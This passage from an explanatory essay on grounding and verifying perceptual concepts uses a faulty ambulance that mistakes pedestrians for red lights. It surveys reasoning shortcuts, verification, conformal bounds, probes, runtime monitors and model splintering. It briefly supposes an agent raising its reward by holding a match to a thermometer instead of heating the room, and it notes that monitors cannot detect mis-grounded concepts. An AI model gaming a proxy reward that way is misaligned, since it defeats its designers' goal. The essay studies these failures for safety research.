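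These theorems also assume that different values of the factors never produce the same observation. A car can't intervene on traffic lights, but designers could in a simulator. A car waiting at a junction could collect pairs of images from before and after the light changes, but the light and the pedestrians would tend to change together, because pedestrians start to cross when the car's light turns red.

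Even when the assumptions hold, the network recovers the factors in no particular order and on an arbitrary scale. It may isolate the state of the traffic light without linking it to the name `red_light`, though a few labels can supply that link. The theorems also mostly concern continuous factors, such as position and brightness, whereas `red_light` is a yes-or-no category whose boundary people chose. Bortolotti and colleagues cite 2024 work by Goutham Rajendran and colleagues that covers discrete concepts but requires data from several environments.

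### Making a system uncertain about affected concepts

When designers have used every practical method and some shortcuts remain, they can try to find out which concepts the shortcuts affect. These concepts are hard to spot in ordinary systems, which, according to Marconato and colleagues, tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts.

BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several concept extractors on the same task and averages their outputs. An extra term in the training objective pushes the extractors towards different solutions. If one switches on `red_light` for both pedestrians and red lights, and another uses `pedestrian` for both, the average is uncertain about these two concepts. Under the stricter rule, both extractors must get `green_light` right whenever the car may go, so the average stays confident about it in those scenes. The actions stay correct because every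 extractor gives the correct action.

Suppose the ambulance used the averaged concepts of these two extractors. In an emergency, it would give "go" and "stop" a probability of 50% each, whether it faced a red light or a pedestrian. Its designers could make it stop unless it is nearly certain that it may go. It would then wait at red lights even in an emergency, which defeats the purpose of the emergency rule but is much better than driving at people.

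Many systems can't represent this kind of uncertainty with a single extractor, because they treat concepts as independent given the image. Suppose an XOR image shows 1 and 0. A system that can't rule out the double flip should give 50% to "1, 0" and 50% to "0, 1". But if it gives each bit an independent probability, each bit must have a 50% chance of being 1, so all four combinations get 25%. Half the probability then goes to the wrong XOR answer, and training pushes the system back to a confident reading. BEARS avoids this by averaging complete readings from different extractors.

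NeSyDM, a successor by Emile van Krieken and colleagues, uses a single extractor based on *diffusion*. The extractor starts with every concept hidden and fills them in over several steps, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM matched or beat BEARS on how well its confidence reflected its accuracy, and on concept accuracy in unfamiliar situations.

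Neither method removes a shortcut, but designers can use the uncertainty to decide where labels would be most useful. In experiments with BEARS, asking people to label the most uncertain concepts improved the concepts with fewer labels than standard selection methods. BEARS requires more computation, since it needs about 5 to 10 extractors, and its answers are sometimes less accurate. In the digit-addition experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues, where systems also learned the rule, a version of BEARS scored 0.76 on the sums and the same system without it scored 0.91, although both scores varied considerably between runs.

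Agreement between the extractors is also weaker evidence than disagreement. If one shortcut is much easier to learn than the others, all the extractors may learn it despite the term that pushes them apart, and their average will then be wrong with high confidence.

### Symbols derived from a robot's own skills

All these methods start with a concept that people have chosen. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez start instead with skills that a robot already has, such as opening a cupboard or picking up a bottle, and ask which symbols it needs to plan with those skills.

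A skill has a *precondition*, the set of states in which the robot can use it, and an *effect*, the set of states it may end up in. Suppose the robot starts somewhere in a set of states *Z*<sub>0</sub> and plans to use skill 1 and then skill 2. The plan is certain to be possible if

*Z*<sub>0</sub> ⊆ Pre(1)  and  *Z*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ Pre(2),

where *Z*<sub>1</sub> is the set of states that skill 1 can lead to from *Z*<sub>0</sub>. Longer plans repeat the second check. The robot therefore needs symbols for the preconditions of its skills and a way to work out their effects. Konidaris and colleagues prove that these are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether the robot can carry out any given sequence of its skills. They also prove a version for skills with uncertain outcomes, in which the symbols stand for probability distributions and give the correct probability that a plan will succeed.

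In the final experiment, a physical robot learned its symbols from its own depth images, map locations and joint angles, then used them to plan. The proofs apply exactly only if the robot knows the true preconditions and effects of its actions, and a robot that learns these from a limited number of attempts has only an approximation.

This guarantee doesn't require any human labels, but it ensures only that the concepts are useful to the robot. A symbol for "states in which I can pick up the bottle" might exclude a bottle that is too far back on the shelf, and nothing in the proof requires a symbol that means "bottle". If a car's only skills were stopping and driving on, it might need just one symbol for "safe to drive on", which would be off for both pedestrians and red lights. That symbol would be sufficient for every plan the car could make, but its designers would still have no `red_light`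 symbol to give to the ambulance.

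## Testing and proving that a perceptual concept is correct

Before the ambulance's designers reuse `red_light`, they will want evidence that it responds to red lights. A proof would be ideal, because it could cover images that nobody has thought to test. Chip designers routinely prove that circuits behave as intended, but nobody can write down exactly what a proof about a perceptual concept should establish.

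### The specification problem

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) explain that a verification tool needs a model of the system *S*, a model of its environment *E*, and a property Φ. The tool checks whether *S* satisfies Φ in *E*, and usually provides a counterexample if it doesn't. Φ must be a precise mathematical statement. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, Φ says that the output contains the same numbers as the input and that none is smaller than the one before it. Seshia and colleagues have no direct answer to what Φ would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects.

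*CAMUS* (2019) explains why it is so hard to prove that a perceptual concept is correct. Stating mathematically that a car detected every pedestrian in an image requires a function that takes the pixels and returns the correct number and positions of the pedestrians. That function would already be a perfect detector. Nobody knows how to specify which pixels show a pedestrian without something that recognises pedestrians, whereas a programmer can define sorting without having a sorting program.

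Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for example by requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from every object, whereas *CAMUS* proposes using a simulator. An engineer tells the simulator to draw a pedestrian at a certain spot, so she knows what the image contains without having to recognise it. She can then try to prove that the detector finds the pedestrian for every setting of the simulator, but she must also describe at least part of the drawing software mathematically.

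Both proposals avoid defining the concept. A car that keeps its distance from everything could still confuse `red_light` with `pedestrian`, and a rule about distance doesn't forbid running a red light at an empty junction. A proof about simulated pedestrians covers only people who look the way the simulator renders them.

### What a robustness proof establishes

Most proofs about vision networks concern *robustness*, which means that small changes to an image don't change the network's answer. For a network *f*, an image *x*\* and a distance ε, the property is

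if *d*(*x*\*, *x*) ≤ ε, then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*\*),

where *d* might be the largest change to any single pixel value. Testing can only sample the images within ε of *x*\*, but a proof covers all of them.

A detector can have this property and still be wrong about what the image shows. A detector that always answers "no red light" is perfectly robust, and the faulty car's `red_light` could switch on for a pedestrian and stay on for every nearby image. If a person has confirmed that the answer for *x*\* is correct, the proof shows that the same answer is correct for nearby images, as long as ε is too small to change what they show. But if the pedestrian takes two steps to the left, many pixels change by large amounts, and the proof no longer applies.

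Engineers can write down other properties that a good detector should have. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) suggests object permanence, physical plausibility and insensitivity to certain changes in rotation and lighting. For example, a pedestrian detector that fails to detect someone for a single frame is clearly making a mistake. But a detector that classifies statues as people could still satisfy all of these properties.

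### Using one network to specify another

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network supply the missing definition. Their example is a network *f* that steers a car and should slow down whenever a stop sign is in view. They train a separate *specification network* *g* to recognise stop signs, then proceed as follows:

1. State the property in terms of both networks: if *g*(*x*) = "yes", then *f*(*x*) = "decelerate".
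2. Translate the networks into formulas. Each neuron gets a variable *X* and an equation that computes it from the previous layer. For a common type of neuron, *Y* is the weighted sum of its inputs, *X* = 0 if *Y* ≤ 0, and *X* = *Y* if *Y* > 0.
3. Add the opposite of the property: *g* says "yes" and *f* does something other than decelerate.
4. Give everything to a *solver*, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true together. If no such values exist, the property holds for every possible image. If the solver finds some, the values of the input variables are an image on which the car fails.

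In one experiment, Xie and colleagues tested whether a network always named a traffic sign or handwritten digit correctly when the specification network recognised it. The solver proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digit networks, it found counterexamples in all but one case, where it ran out of time. The networks were tiny. The traffic-sign images had 16 × 16 pixels, and the main network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still stresses that verification methods have to scale, because networks can have millions of parameters.

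Counterexamples can be useless if the solver is free to choose any pixels. When Xie and colleagues checked a property of the digit networks without restricting the images, the counterexamples often looked like random noise. They got more recognisable digits by adding an *autoencoder*, a network trained to reconstruct familiar images, and requiring it to reconstruct the counterexample well. The check then depends on another learned network to determine which images are realistic.

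The proof relates *f* to *g*, so it inherits *g*'s mistakes. Once the solver has proved the stop-sign property, *f* can fail to brake for a real stop sign only if *g* misses the sign. Therefore

*P*(*f* doesn't brake | stop sign) ≤ *P*(*g* misses it | stop sign).

If *g* misses 2% of stop signs, the car may fail to brake for up to 2% of them. This result is useful if someone has measured *g*'s error rate, which requires testing. In the extreme case, a specification network that always outputs "no" makes the property trivially true of every car. Marconato and colleagues warn that wrongly grounded concepts undermine this kind of verification. This would happen if engineers used the faulty car's own `pedestrian` symbol as *g*.

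Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A shared stop-sign detector would justify far more testing than any single carmaker would fund. But every car certified against it could miss the same stop signs.

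*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a different substitute for a definition, expressing properties as distances between vectors. A pretrained network turns each observation into a vector, and the specification sets how close that vector must be to a target vector for a real-world concept. The network determines which scenes count as close, so its errors matter in the same way.

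*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) leaves perception out of the guarantee. A model lists findings from a medical image and then gives a diagnosis, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings under a set of clinical rules. If the model reports a shadow that isn't in the image, the diagnosis still passes as long as it follows from the reported findings.

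### Verifying the network and the rule together

Many neuro-symbolic systems produce probabilities instead of definite concepts, which Xie and colleagues' method doesn't handle. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, verify a driving system with two networks. One estimates whether there is a red light and whether there is a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rule requires the car to brake in either case. The probability that the system obeys it is

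*p* = *P*(brake) + *P*(accelerate) × (1 − *P*(red light)) × (1 − *P*(car in front)).

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, *p* = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

To find out how far small changes to the image could lower *p*, the method gives every pixel a range of values and calculates the resulting range for each neuron in turn. It then puts the ranges of the final probabilities into the formula. Suppose *P*(brake) can vary from 0.6 to 0.8, *P*(accelerate) from 0.2 to 0.4, *P*(red light) from 0.5 to 0.7 and *P*(car in front) from 0.7 to 0.9. The lowest possible value of *p* is 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606. This is above 0.5, so the method certifies the image as robust.

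The calculation underestimates the true minimum, which is 0.612, because it combines 0.6 for braking with 0.2 for accelerating, although the two must add up to 1. This never produces a false certificate, but it can prevent the method from certifying a robust system. Manginas and colleagues accept this limitation because the exact calculation is intractable in general, as they prove.

They applied the method to dashcam images of 240 × 320 pixels. The object detector was 97.2% accurate on test images and the action network 96.3%. The share of test images that the method could certify depended heavily on the size of the changes:

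| Largest change to a pixel value | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the largest change in the table is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The last row means only that the method couldn't rule out that such a change would make the car misbehave, not that it would. Manginas and colleagues expect to certify larger changes if engineers train the networks with verification in mind.

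Even a certificate for much larger changes would not show that the detector was right. Suppose there is a red light, but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.02. It also gives 0.01 to a car in front, and the action network gives 0.97 to accelerating. Then *p* = 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97. The calculated probability that the car obeys the rule to brake at red lights is 97%, even though the car drives through one.

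### Counting shortcuts before training

Engineers can also count a task's deterministic shortcuts before training a system, to see whether the task would let it learn the wrong concepts. Counting them by hand soon becomes impractical because the number of possible maps grows doubly exponentially with the number of concepts.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces countrss, a tool that automates the count. It represents each map from true to learned concepts as a table of 0s and 1s, then writes a logical formula that is true of exactly those tables that give the right answer for every training example. A program called a model counter counts the formula's solutions, exactly for small tasks and approximately for larger ones.

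Bortolotti and colleagues demonstrate it on two rules for three bits. AND gives 1 only if all the bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if an odd number of them are.

| Training data | AND: maps that fit | XOR: maps that fit |
|---|---|---|
| All eight combinations | 6 | 24 |
| One example with answer 1 | 48 | 192 |
| One example with answer 0 | 336 | 192 |

We can reproduce these numbers by hand. There are 6 ways to assign the three learned bits to the three true ones. Each learned bit can then copy its true bit, flip it, always be 0 or always be 1, which makes 6 × 4<sup>3</sup> = 384 maps. With complete data, AND forces every bit to be a copy, so only the 6 orderings remain. XOR also allows the system to flip any two bits, so each ordering has 4 versions, which makes 24 maps. Bortolotti and colleagues call all of these maps shortcuts, but each count must include the intended one.

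Like the separate reading of digits, this count assumes that each learned concept depends on only one true concept. If a network reads all three bits together, many more maps fit. Even with complete data, there are 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 for AND and 4<sup>4</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> = 65,536 for XOR. A low count from countrss is therefore reassuring only if the network's design makes it read each concept separately. The tool also can't handle BDD-OIA, the set of real driving scenes, because that task doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

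Designers may care more about whether any shortcuts exist than about how many there are. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Takemura and others that checks whether a set of constraints leaves only the intended map. A positive result proves that the task allows no shortcuts, but a network may still fit the data imperfectly and get some concepts wrong.

### Measuring concepts with rsbench

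The tool is part of rsbench, a collection of tasks known to have shortcuts. Some tasks use arithmetic or logic with handwritten digits, others use coloured shapes, and two involve driving. For most tasks, a generator lets researchers choose which combinations of concepts appear in training and then test a system on other combinations or under a different rule.

The collection includes SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of the driving task. Its generator picks an action, then picks concepts that require that action, and then draws a 3D traffic scene that contains them, so the correct value of every concept is known without anyone labeling the images. Bortolotti and colleagues use it to run the autonomous ambulance example as an experiment, training systems on the ordinary traffic rules and testing them with an emergency rule.

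Besides ordinary accuracy scores for concepts, rsbench reports *concept collapse*, which measures how many of the available concept values a system leaves unused:

collapse = 1 − (number of values the system uses) / (number of values available).

A system that uses only five of ten available digits has a collapse of 0.5. Swaps don't affect collapse, because a system that swaps 0 and 1 still uses both values.

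These are the results on SDD-OIA. All scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score is good except for collapse:

| System | Actions | Concepts | Collapse | Actions, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
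| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The ordinary network was best at choosing actions under the original rules, but its performance fell the most when the rules changed. The bottleneck network had the highest concept score, after training on about 700 examples with concept labels, but Bortolotti and colleagues think its final layer was too simple to compute the right action from its concepts. CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the internet, had the lowest concept score, yet its performance fell the least when the rules changed.

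The concept scores in the last two rows are less reliable than the others, so these results may not show that good concepts matter little under a new rule. Neither system has an explicit symbol for a red light, so the researchers had to extract concepts from its internal activity, and they warn that the extraction can add noise.

### Statistical bounds

A random sample of labelled images gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a mathematical definition of a red light. The labellers only have to recognise one. Suppose `red_light` is wrong on a fraction *p* of all the images the car will meet. The chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* independent test images is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* were so high that this chance was below 5%, a perfect score would be surprising, so we can set the bound where it equals 5%:

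(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 3,000 images and no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, as in the first section. It rises to about 0.16% with one error, 0.26% with three and 0.57% with ten. To lower the bound to one in a million, the engineers would need about three million labelled images and no errors.

The images also have to be independent. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but a detector that gets the first frame right will probably get the next few hundred right too. The engineers cannot correct the detector after seeing its mistakes and then retest it on the same images. If they want the bounds to hold for all 21 concepts in the driving task at once, a simple correction roughly doubles each one, to 0.2%.

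A concept can have a low overall error rate and still always be wrong in a rare kind of scene. Suppose only one image in 2,000 shows a pedestrian and no red light. The faulty `red_light` is wrong in every such scene, but a random sample of 3,000 images has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. The engineers can avoid this by drawing a separate random sample of images with pedestrians, but only if they already suspect that pedestrians cause errors.

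The bound applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the engineers tested the car in summer, and snow covers the road in 5% of the images it records in winter. Even if nothing else has changed, the error rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5% ≈ 5.1%, because the summer tests give no information about snow. Testing on more summer images would reduce only the first term.

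### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes a guarantee about sets of answers. The detector may answer "red or amber" when it is unsure, and the method controls how often the correct answer is missing from the set. Engineers can use it with any network, however badly trained:

1. Collect labelled images that the network hasn't been trained on, say 999 of them.
2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so that bad mistakes get high scores.
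3. To be right 95% of the time, sort the scores and take the 950th smallest, because 950 is 95% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score would be at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the network gives 0.55 to red, 0.40 to amber and 0.05 to green, the set is {red, amber}. The new image is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000 images, so its correct label has at least a 95% chance of falling within the threshold. The only assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the 1,000 images, including the new one, were equally likely to have arrived in any order.

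The guarantee is an average over all images. If red lights appear in 10% of them, the sets could leave out "red" for half of the red lights, be right about everything else, and still reach 95%. Engineers can choose a separate threshold for each true label, but this takes more labelled images of the rarer labels. A bad network can also meet the guarantee by giving large sets, but a set containing red, amber and green is useless to a car.

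Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If snow makes the network assign low probabilities to the correct labels, more of them will fall below the threshold, and the car will get no warning that the 95% guarantee no longer holds. If engineers know how much more common each kind of scene has become, they can weight the calibration images to match. This helps when the car moves from a town with few night journeys to one with many, but it can't correct for snow if none of the calibration images contain it.

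### Probes and interventions on internal states

When a network has no explicit symbol for a concept, researchers can look for the concept with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict it from the network's internal activity. For ordinary networks and CLIP, rsbench uses a method of this kind called TCAV, which compares the activity for images with and without a concept and finds a direction that separates the two groups.

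A successful probe shows that information about the concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The faulty car's extractor probably distinguishes a person from a lamp in its early layers, since they look different, and merges them only at the end. A probe for pedestrians could therefore work perfectly on those early layers while `red_light` still applied to both. The probe also learns from labelled images, so it may detect something that merely appears alongside the concept in those images.

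Researchers can test whether a network uses a state by changing that state and watching the output, as Wu and colleagues did when they disabled attention heads. Kenneth Li and colleagues applied this test to a network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained probes to read the board position from the network's activity, then edited the activity to represent a different position. The network then predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

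Later work on the same network shows that a probe can miss a concept that differs slightly from ours. Simple probes did poorly when researchers trained them to detect whether each disc was black or white. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes did well when trained to detect whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network kept track of the board, but in categories the first researchers hadn't thought of.

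A symbol's extension depends on what switches it on, and intervening on the symbol shows only its effects. If an engineer forces the faulty car's `red_light` off while someone is crossing, the car will drive on. This confirms that the symbol controls the brakes, but she already knew that from the rule. She would learn more about its extension by changing the scene, for example by adding a pedestrian to a picture of an empty road and checking whether `red_light` switches on.

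### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes designing powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three components. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. The guarantee might be an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification.

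In a world model, engineers can define a pedestrian exactly, for instance as an object of a certain type with a position and a speed, and state that the car must not hit one. This solves the specification problem inside the model, but the car has to act on camera images of real people. The world model therefore also has to describe how real people appear in camera images. *CAMUS* had the same problem with its simulator.

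Critics object that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the physical world unless the model is accurate. If the verifier proves that the probability of hitting a pedestrian is at most δ in the model, and the model underestimates the real probability by at most η, then the real probability is at most δ + η. The verifier can make δ as small as the design allows, but η is empirical, and no proof inside the model can reduce it. Seshia and colleagues had already pointed out in 2016 that engineers may be unable even to list all the relevant features of a city street at rush hour.

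*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection. It says a world model need not be complete, because the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. It also recommends that the model be cautious where possible, allowing for more than will really happen. For example, if engineers assume that any pedestrian can step into the road at any moment, their proof doesn't depend on predicting what pedestrians will do.

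However, Seshia and colleagues warned that models that allow for too many possibilities produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. If the model assumes that anyone on the pavement might step out at any moment, a car may be able to pass them only at walking pace. Caution about people's movements also doesn't help with a person the detector misses. To cover that case, the model would have to allow for undetected people anywhere on the road, and then no moving car would count as safe.

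Another approach is to check the model's assumptions while the system is running. Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can monitor efficiently. A car can monitor its speed, its location and whether its camera works, but it can't directly monitor the assumption that its detector has found every pedestrian, because that would require a record of the pedestrians the detector missed. A radar or laser sensor would sometimes reveal an obstacle that the camera missed, which makes the assumption safer to rely on but doesn't prove it.

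By 2026, some researchers were relying less on perception and more on the system around it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the link between physical observations and symbolic concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and that perception alone can't remove the resulting uncertainty. They list writing specifications and keeping symbolic models faithful to reality among the open research problems.

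In their design, a capable learned controller drives while being monitored, and a simpler, verified controller can take over. Each perception component has a contract that specifies the conditions it needs, such as a certain sensor quality, and the requirements its output should meet when those conditions hold. The contract can include error bounds from conformal prediction. When the component reports a pedestrian, it must also report its evidence and uncertainty, and it should output "unknown" when its conditions fail.

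This protects against errors the component can detect. An ambulance built this way could slow down in fog because its camera reported poor visibility. But on a clear day, with a working camera and a person in the road, the faulty `red_light` would switch on with high confidence, and the monitor could not detect from the component's report that `red_light` meant the wrong thing.

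## What happens to rules and goals when an agent's concepts change

A test of `red_light` covers only the version of the network that the engineers tested. If perceptual concepts have to stay open to revision, as Waismann's and Wang's arguments suggest, an agent will eventually replace or refine the concepts used in its rules. Suppose a later version of the car's network replaces its single category for red lights with separate ones for steady red lamps, flashing red lamps and red arrows. The rule still requires the car to stop at a red light, but the old concept now has three possible successors. The car can't apply the rule until someone, or some procedure, decides which of them the rule covers.

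### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an *ontological crisis* when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal is no longer well defined. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all.

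Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the room, and the reading is only a proxy for it. An agent rewarded for the reading could raise it by holding a match to the thermometer instead of heating the room.

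He proposes translating the goal instead. The goal is a utility function *U* that gives a number to each state of the old model, *O*<sub>0</sub>. A map φ translates each state of the new model, *O*<sub>1</sub>, into a state of *O*<sub>0</sub>, and the new state gets the value *U* gives to its translation. If the map is uncertain, it gives each new state a set of possible translations with probabilities, and the agent averages their values, weighted by those probabilities.

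To find φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes the two models agree best. He also needs a second map, φ<sup>−1</sup>, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse. The comparison goes as follows:

1. Translate a new state into the old model with φ.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will do.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ<sup>−1</sup>, and compare it with what the new model predicts.
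4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare the sensor readings that the models expect.

The procedure chooses the two maps that minimise the total disagreement,

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> [*D*(*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ φ<sup>−1</sup>*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup>φ) + *D*(*T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> ‖ φ*T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup>φ<sup>−1</sup>)] + *D*(*A*<sub>1</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>0</sub>φ) + *D*(*A*<sub>0</sub> ‖ *A*<sub>1</sub>φ<sup>−1</sup>).

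Here *T<sup>x</sup>* contains a model's predictions for action *x*, and *A* contains the readings it expects in each state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra matrix in each of the last two terms, which makes their dimensions inconsistent. This version follows his description in words.)

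### When one state becomes two

Suppose a robot operates a drinks machine with a single button. In its old model, the tray either holds a cup or is empty, and each press switches from one to the other. Half the cups look dark from above and half look pale, which the model treats as chance. The robot's goal gives 1 to a cup on the tray and 0 to an empty tray. It then adopts a better model, in which the dark cups hold coffee and the pale ones hold water from rinsing the machine. De Blanc's procedure gives this translation:

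| New state | Translated into the old model | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cup of coffee | Cup | 1 |
| Cup of rinsing water | Cup | 1 |
| Empty tray | Empty tray | 0 |

No other map does better. With this one, the two models agree exactly about what the button does, and they disagree about colour only because the old model cannot predict it. But the robot now values rinsing water as highly as coffee. The people who wrote the goal probably wanted coffee, though an engineer testing the cup dispenser might have been happy with either. The procedure can't take these preferences into account, because the quantity it minimises doesn't include *U*.

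De Blanc tested the procedure on a corridor. The agent at first believes that the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five places. A computer program searched for the best maps by making small improvements from random starting points. It found several different solutions that no small change would improve, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

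| New place | Translated into the old model |
|---|---|
| First | First |
| Second | Second |
| Third | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third |
| Fifth | Fourth |

The resulting goal, as expected, assigns a value of 1 to the new right end and 0 everywhere else. This case is easy because the agent's sensor identifies the end of the corridor. De Blanc admits that one could also argue, less plausibly, for standing one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

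A rule about the middle of the corridor is harder to translate. Suppose the floor is wet in the second place of the old model, so the designers give that place a value of −1. In the new model, the second place gets −1 and the third gets −0.503. The floor in the third place is presumably either wet or dry, but the agent will treat stepping there as about half a violation and will step there for any reward above 0.503.

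The exact number is also arbitrary, because both corridors look the same with left and right swapped. The mirror image of this map scores equally well, and it would make the penalty 0.496. The difference is tiny here, but the criterion can leave a tie, which the program breaks according to its starting point. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same, so it couldn't help a car that gets a new camera.

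### Armstrong's definition of a symbol

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Stuart Armstrong, who later worked on these problems at the company Aligned AI, offers what he calls a "derisively simple" solution to the symbol grounding problem. By his definition, an agent's internal variable *X* is a symbol for a feature *Y* of the world, within a set of environments *E*, if and only if knowing *X* lets us predict *Y* well within *E*. One way to measure this is the conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*), the uncertainty about *Y* that remains once we know *X*.

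The faulty car shows why the definition includes *E*. Suppose half of all scenes contain a red light, so that without any information our uncertainty about it is 1 bit. Its `red_light` also switches on for pedestrians, who appear independently of the lights. The uncertainty that remains after checking the symbol depends on how common they are:

| Scenes with a pedestrian | Remaining uncertainty about the red light |
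|---|---|
| None | 0 bits |
| 10% | 0.24 bits |
| 50% | 0.69 bits |

On Armstrong's definition, the same symbol in the same network is perfectly grounded on a road without pedestrians and poorly grounded in a busy town centre.

Armstrong uses this to reinterpret Searle's claim that a thermostat has no beliefs about temperature. In a laboratory, the current in the thermostat's wire predicts the temperature almost perfectly. If someone leaves the thermometer in the sun or connects a different wire, the thermostat's variable still follows the current but no longer matches the temperature. A person trying to report the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade. But a clever enough adversary could fool the person too, so Armstrong thinks it is useful to ask in which environments each of them goes wrong.

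Armstrong's other example is a network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its output predicts "black" and "cat" equally well, and Armstrong says that asking which it really stands for "has no real meaning" in the training environment. The question has an answer only once someone shows the network a white cat or a black dog. Fodor reached the same conclusion about the frog, but he used it as an objection to a theory, while Armstrong treats it as a fact about the environment.

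However, the definition does not fully test whether a concept is the intended one. A `red_light` symbol that was on exactly when there was no red light would leave zero uncertainty, because anyone who knew about the reversal could predict the light perfectly. Low conditional entropy shows that a symbol carries the information, but designers still have to check which value goes with which state of the world.

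### Model splintering

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview, Armstrong describes *model splintering* as the breakdown of the features or concepts that a goal or reward function depends on. One of his examples is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. If an agent had a goal that mentioned the ether, the goal would have needed a new interpretation when physicists abandoned the idea.

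An agent's concepts can change without changing what its reward means. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that earns a reward when a person clicks on "happiness" after an interaction and loses it for a click on "disappointment". If the AI starts to notice whether the person was in a good mood beforehand, it can predict the clicks better, but the reward still means the same thing. If it starts to notice whether the person smiles, the reward may splinter. If smiles and clicks on "happiness" go together throughout training but separate later, the reward could be for either.

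More formally, Armstrong asks which reward functions in the new model agree with the old one in every situation the old one covered. If all the natural candidates also agree in the new situations, the agent can carry on. If they disagree, the reward has splintered, and he suggests that the agent should act cautiously or ask people what they want. If every cup in the robot's training had held coffee, "any cup" and "coffee only" would both fit its past rewards. They would disagree about the first cup of rinsing water, so the robot could stop and ask, whereas De Blanc's procedure would give it a number without warning it of the disagreement.

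Armstrong restricts the comparison to "natural" candidates, meaning simple ones, but leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement between candidates should count. Some restriction is needed because the reward "any cup except the one served at noon next Tuesday" also fits past data, and an agent that took such candidates seriously would never stop asking questions.

A reward can splinter in two ways. One is for the agent to meet something unfamiliar, as when a white cat confuses the pet classifier even though the classifier's categories haven't changed. The other is for the agent's own categories to change, as the robot's did while the drinks machine went on producing the same drinks. Engineers who watch only for unfamiliar surroundings might notice the white cat, but they would miss the robot's new model.

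### The coin at the end of the level

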